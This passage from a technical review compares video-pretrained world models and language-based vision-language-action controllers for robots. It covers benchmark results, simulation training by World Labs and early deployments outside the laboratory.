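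A latent world model can also control a robot, by predicting the results of movements that a program proposes. According to Ye and colleagues, Meta's V-JEPA 2 could do this after further training on 62 hours of robot data. As in the navigation experiment by Tong and colleagues, the program searches for movements whose predicted result best matches a picture of the goal, and repeats the search after each movement. Assran and colleagues reported that robot arms in two laboratories new to the model picked up and placed a cup this way in 80% of attempts. However, the team first had to find a camera position that worked, because the model had to infer from the image how the robot's directions of movement related to the camera's view.

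The same kind of search can improve a language-based controller. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a latent world model chose among eight movements proposed by a vision-language-action model, which raised success on 16 tasks from 65% to 77%. The world model didn't help on tasks with new objects or motions, where success stayed near zero because the vision-language-action model proposed no good movements.

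### Two designs with the same robot data

The largest reported advantage for video pretraining comes from Ye and colleagues. They recorded about 500 hours of the AgiBot G1, a mobile two-armed robot, with little repetition, in 22 places including homes, supermarkets and offices. They trained DreamZero and two vision-language-action models, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, on these recordings for the same number of steps. A second experiment used DROID, a public collection of recordings from a single-armed Franka robot.

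They tested the models in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects. These recordings also did not include the new tasks in the table, such as ironing and untying shoelaces on the AgiBot. The scores are the average percentage of each task completed.

| Robot and tasks | DreamZero | Best language-based model, with earlier robot training | Language-based models without earlier robot training |
|---|---|---|---|
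| AgiBot G1, familiar tasks | 62.2 | 27.4 | near 0 |
| AgiBot G1, new tasks | 39.5 | 16.3 | under 1 |
| Franka, new tasks | 49 | 33 | – |

The last column is the fairest comparison, because DreamZero had no earlier robot training either. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) lists three language-based controllers that score near the maximum on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, without any earlier robot training. The near-zero scores in the last column may therefore show that this training recipe works badly with varied, unrepeated demonstrations, rather than that language pretraining is almost useless for controlling a robot.

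Size doesn't explain the difference, since language-based versions with 5 and 14 billion parameters both scored zero in a smaller experiment, while DreamZero scored 21% and 50% at those sizes. But DreamZero also kept learning to predict video while it trained on the robot data, so it learned from every frame as well as every movement. The models therefore differ in their training objective as well as their pretraining. DreamZero's lead is also smaller when only completed tasks are counted. On the new Franka tasks, it fully succeeded in 9 of 40 attempts (22.5%), compared with 5 of 40 (12.5%) for the better of its rivals.

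*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference between a robot controller built on a language model and one built on a video model. Both were trained on the same 354 hours of robot data, 273 real and 81 simulated, plus up to about 1,850 hours of first-person video of people using their hands. After further training on simulated kitchen tasks, the language-based controller succeeded in 43.8% of 240 attempts and the video-based one in 45.4%, a difference of four attempts. However, the video model had 14 billion parameters and the language model had 4 billion. A 5-billion-parameter video model gained much less from the human video, so the near-tie might not hold at equal size.

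*OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared StarVLA, which is language-based, with Fast-WAM, which is video-based. Neither had earlier robot training. Fast-WAM did better on simulated tasks that resembled the training data, but on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the scenes, StarVLA scored 74.1% and Fast-WAM 51.5%. The gap was widest when the test changed the background (95.7% to 53.7%), moved the camera (52.5% to 16.4%) or added noise to the picture (73.0% to 37.7%).

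The camera result counts against the idea that video teaches geometry. A controller that represented the cup's position in the room should be able to pick up the cup when the camera view changes slightly. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to predicting pixels over many future frames, because errors accumulate when the picture looks unfamiliar. Two other world action models, one predicting V-JEPA 2.1 features and the other a single future frame, scored above 80% with the camera moved. So the weakness comes from a particular prediction task, although the model predicting V-JEPA 2.1 features had also trained on much more robot data.

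On real robots, Wang and colleagues' own video-based model completed 99 of 120 single-arm attempts, while π0.5 completed 66. On a harder set of 18 two-armed tasks, their model succeeded 24.4% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 12.8% of the time. The two models differed in both pretraining data and design, and Wang and colleagues conclude that neither design is outright better.

Differences within each family complicate all these comparisons. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) tested three language-based backbones in the same controller. Gemma 4 was strong on structured tasks, but only the controller with PaliGemma 2 ever folded a shirt, and larger backbones were not consistently better. The result of comparing one language-based controller with one video-based controller therefore depends partly on which two networks were chosen.

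### Changing the objective and keeping the network

*VLAFlow* (2026), from the carmaker Li Auto, used one architecture and about 5,000 hours of robot data to compare four training objectives: movements alone, movements with language, movements with a latent prediction of the future, and all three. Language training helped preserve the model's general understanding of words and pictures, while predicting the future improved its grasp of an action's consequences. This is better evidence about the two kinds of knowledge than the comparisons between finished systems, because neither the robot data nor the network changed. But every version started from a multimodal language model, so the study can't show what a video generator would have added.

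*What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) found that robot models transferred best to unfamiliar conditions when they were trained to predict features from image-recognition networks. Predicting features designed for reconstructing images helped less in those conditions, but still beat training on movements alone.

A controller may not need to predict the future. *GenPA* (2026) turned an image generator into a robot controller and found that estimating the depth of the current image was a simple and effective extra task. This result fits Li's emphasis on 3D structure better than her criticism of language models, since engineers could add the same task to a language-based controller.

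Some useful pretraining involves no vision. *LA4VLA* (2026) trained a model to predict movements from instructions and the robot's current position, with the images hidden. This pretraining made the model better at following instructions on real robots, even though the architecture, computing budget and later robot training were unchanged. A controller evidently has to learn, among other things, how words such as "push" relate to the motions they describe.

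### What language and video each contribute

Language pretraining mostly helps a robot work out what to do. Ye and colleagues grant that a language-based controller can move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because it learned from the web what the singer looks like. π0.7 can respond to "pick up an object I would use to eat soup". Tests that removed parts of π0.5's training data also support this. According to Kadam and Parsa, web data helped mainly with unfamiliar objects, while data from other robots mattered most in unfamiliar homes.

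Language also helps with long tasks, because a model can split them into written steps. DreamZero's context covers less than seven seconds of video, and its developers expect long tasks to need either a separate planner or a much longer memory. Physical Intelligence said in March 2026 that its memory system let language-based controllers do tasks lasting more than ten minutes.

Google has taken this approach further with two general-purpose models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, introduced in October and November 2026. Kadam and Parsa report that the models control robot arms by planning a task, then writing and running code. Google has not published the method, so it isn't clear how much of the geometry the models handle and how much they leave to other software. Still, these systems show that a model can direct a robot through a one-dimensional string of text.

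Video pretraining helps robots more than language pretraining does with how to move. Ye and colleagues say that a language-based controller can't untie a shoelace unless its robot data includes that skill, whereas a video generator may have been trained on video of people doing it. Video is also useful without a record of joint movements. Adding 12 minutes of video of people doing nine new tasks raised DreamZero's average progress on them from 38.3% to 54.3%.

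Neither kind of pretraining helps much with fine contact. In *EgoStudy*, more human video made both controllers better at predicting where the wrist should go, but did not consistently improve their predictions of wrist rotation or finger positions. Yuan and colleagues suspect that errors in the estimated hand positions hide such small movements, and that human and robot hands need different adjustments to keep hold of an object. DreamZero's developers also list tasks that need sub-centimetre accuracy, such as inserting a key, as a weakness.

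Explicit geometry seems to help with unfamiliar arrangements, but less with unfamiliar instructions. *GWM-VLA* (2026) added a geometry-aware prediction task to a language-based controller and compared it with π0.5 after training both on the same 100 demonstrations. The new controller did better when objects were in new places, but on new tasks it succeeded 53.3% of the time and π0.5 60.0%, a small difference given ten attempts per task.

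The two designs are also converging. π0.7 uses generated pictures, and some world action models now include a reasoning module based on a language model. In March 2026, NVIDIA, which makes the language-based GR00T N1.6, previewed a successor built on DreamZero.

### Training in simulation

Robots can also learn in simulation, whichever kind of network controls them. A simulator can restart after each failure without anyone having to reset the objects by hand. Engineers already use simulation to develop drones and four-legged walking robots. Handling objects is harder to simulate, because a small error in friction or shape can determine whether a cup slips.

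World Labs entered this field on 21 July 2026, when it announced its acquisition of SceniX, a robotics company that turns real tasks into simulations. SceniX's co-founder Yunzhu Li is an assistant professor at Columbia University, according to the notes for *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026). A week later, World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) described the method, which the company calls real-to-sim-to-real.

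The team first records a real robot, its surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task, and rebuilds them in simulation. To check the simulation, they run the same movements in it and on the real robot, and compare what happens to the objects. They then vary the lighting, clutter, physical properties and camera position, train a controller in the resulting scenes, and transfer it to the real robot.

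World Labs reports that controllers trained this way ran for an hour without human help on each of five tasks, including routing a power cord around a refrigerator with a two-armed robot and picking single pencils out of a dense pile with a robot arm. The company says the controllers used "zero real-world training data", which is true of their own training, but someone still had to record each real task, including demonstrations, to build the simulation.

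World Labs also tested whether simulated success predicts real success, using a task where a robot passes a cube from one hand to the other. The team ran each version of a controller 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on the real robot. In each case, half of the attempts used cube positions outside the controller's training range. Versions that did better in simulation also did better in reality, and they failed in similar places.

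This is encouraging, but it covers one task, and the real-robot tests are too small to confirm the ranking of controllers with similar success rates. For a controller that succeeds 70% of the time, the typical error in a score from 50 attempts is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. Two versions five points apart could easily come out in the wrong order on the real robot, however good the simulation is. World Labs says a useful simulation has to rank controllers correctly but need not match their exact success rates. Kadam and Parsa cite an earlier system, SimplerEnv, whose simulated results correlated strongly with real ones for two robot setups.

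These results support Li's view that simulators are the most consequential kind of world model, at least for training robots. They give weaker support to the argument for a separate kind of network. World Labs says the method works with any controller, so a language-based one could learn from the same simulated rooms.

### Robots outside the laboratory

Li has been cautious about what robots can do. In the June taxonomy essay, World Labs wrote that almost all recent robot demonstrations took place in "heavily constrained laboratory setups, with narrow object sets and short task horizons". It added that none had been proven at the complexity, variability or duration that real use requires.

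Benchmark results support this caution. Kadam and Parsa describe two language-based controllers that had scored above 90% on LIBERO but fell to zero when objects were moved slightly from their training positions.

Some robots were already working outside the laboratory when the essay appeared. In February, a robot running Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model operated without human help 92% of the time at Sea Breeze Cleaners, a laundry business, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). The same model packaged 165 items an hour in a warehouse. The tests of π0.7 in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms followed in April.

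Li's point about location is therefore out of date, but the point about variety and duration mostly stands. At 92% autonomy, a robot would need about 38 minutes of help in an eight-hour shift. The laundry and the warehouse each gave the robot one repetitive job, and the figures come from the company that makes the model. World Labs' own hour-long runs also covered one task at a time. A household robot would have to switch between many jobs in a room that changes every day. In the closest published test, DreamZero's new tasks in new places, the robot completed about 40% of the average task.
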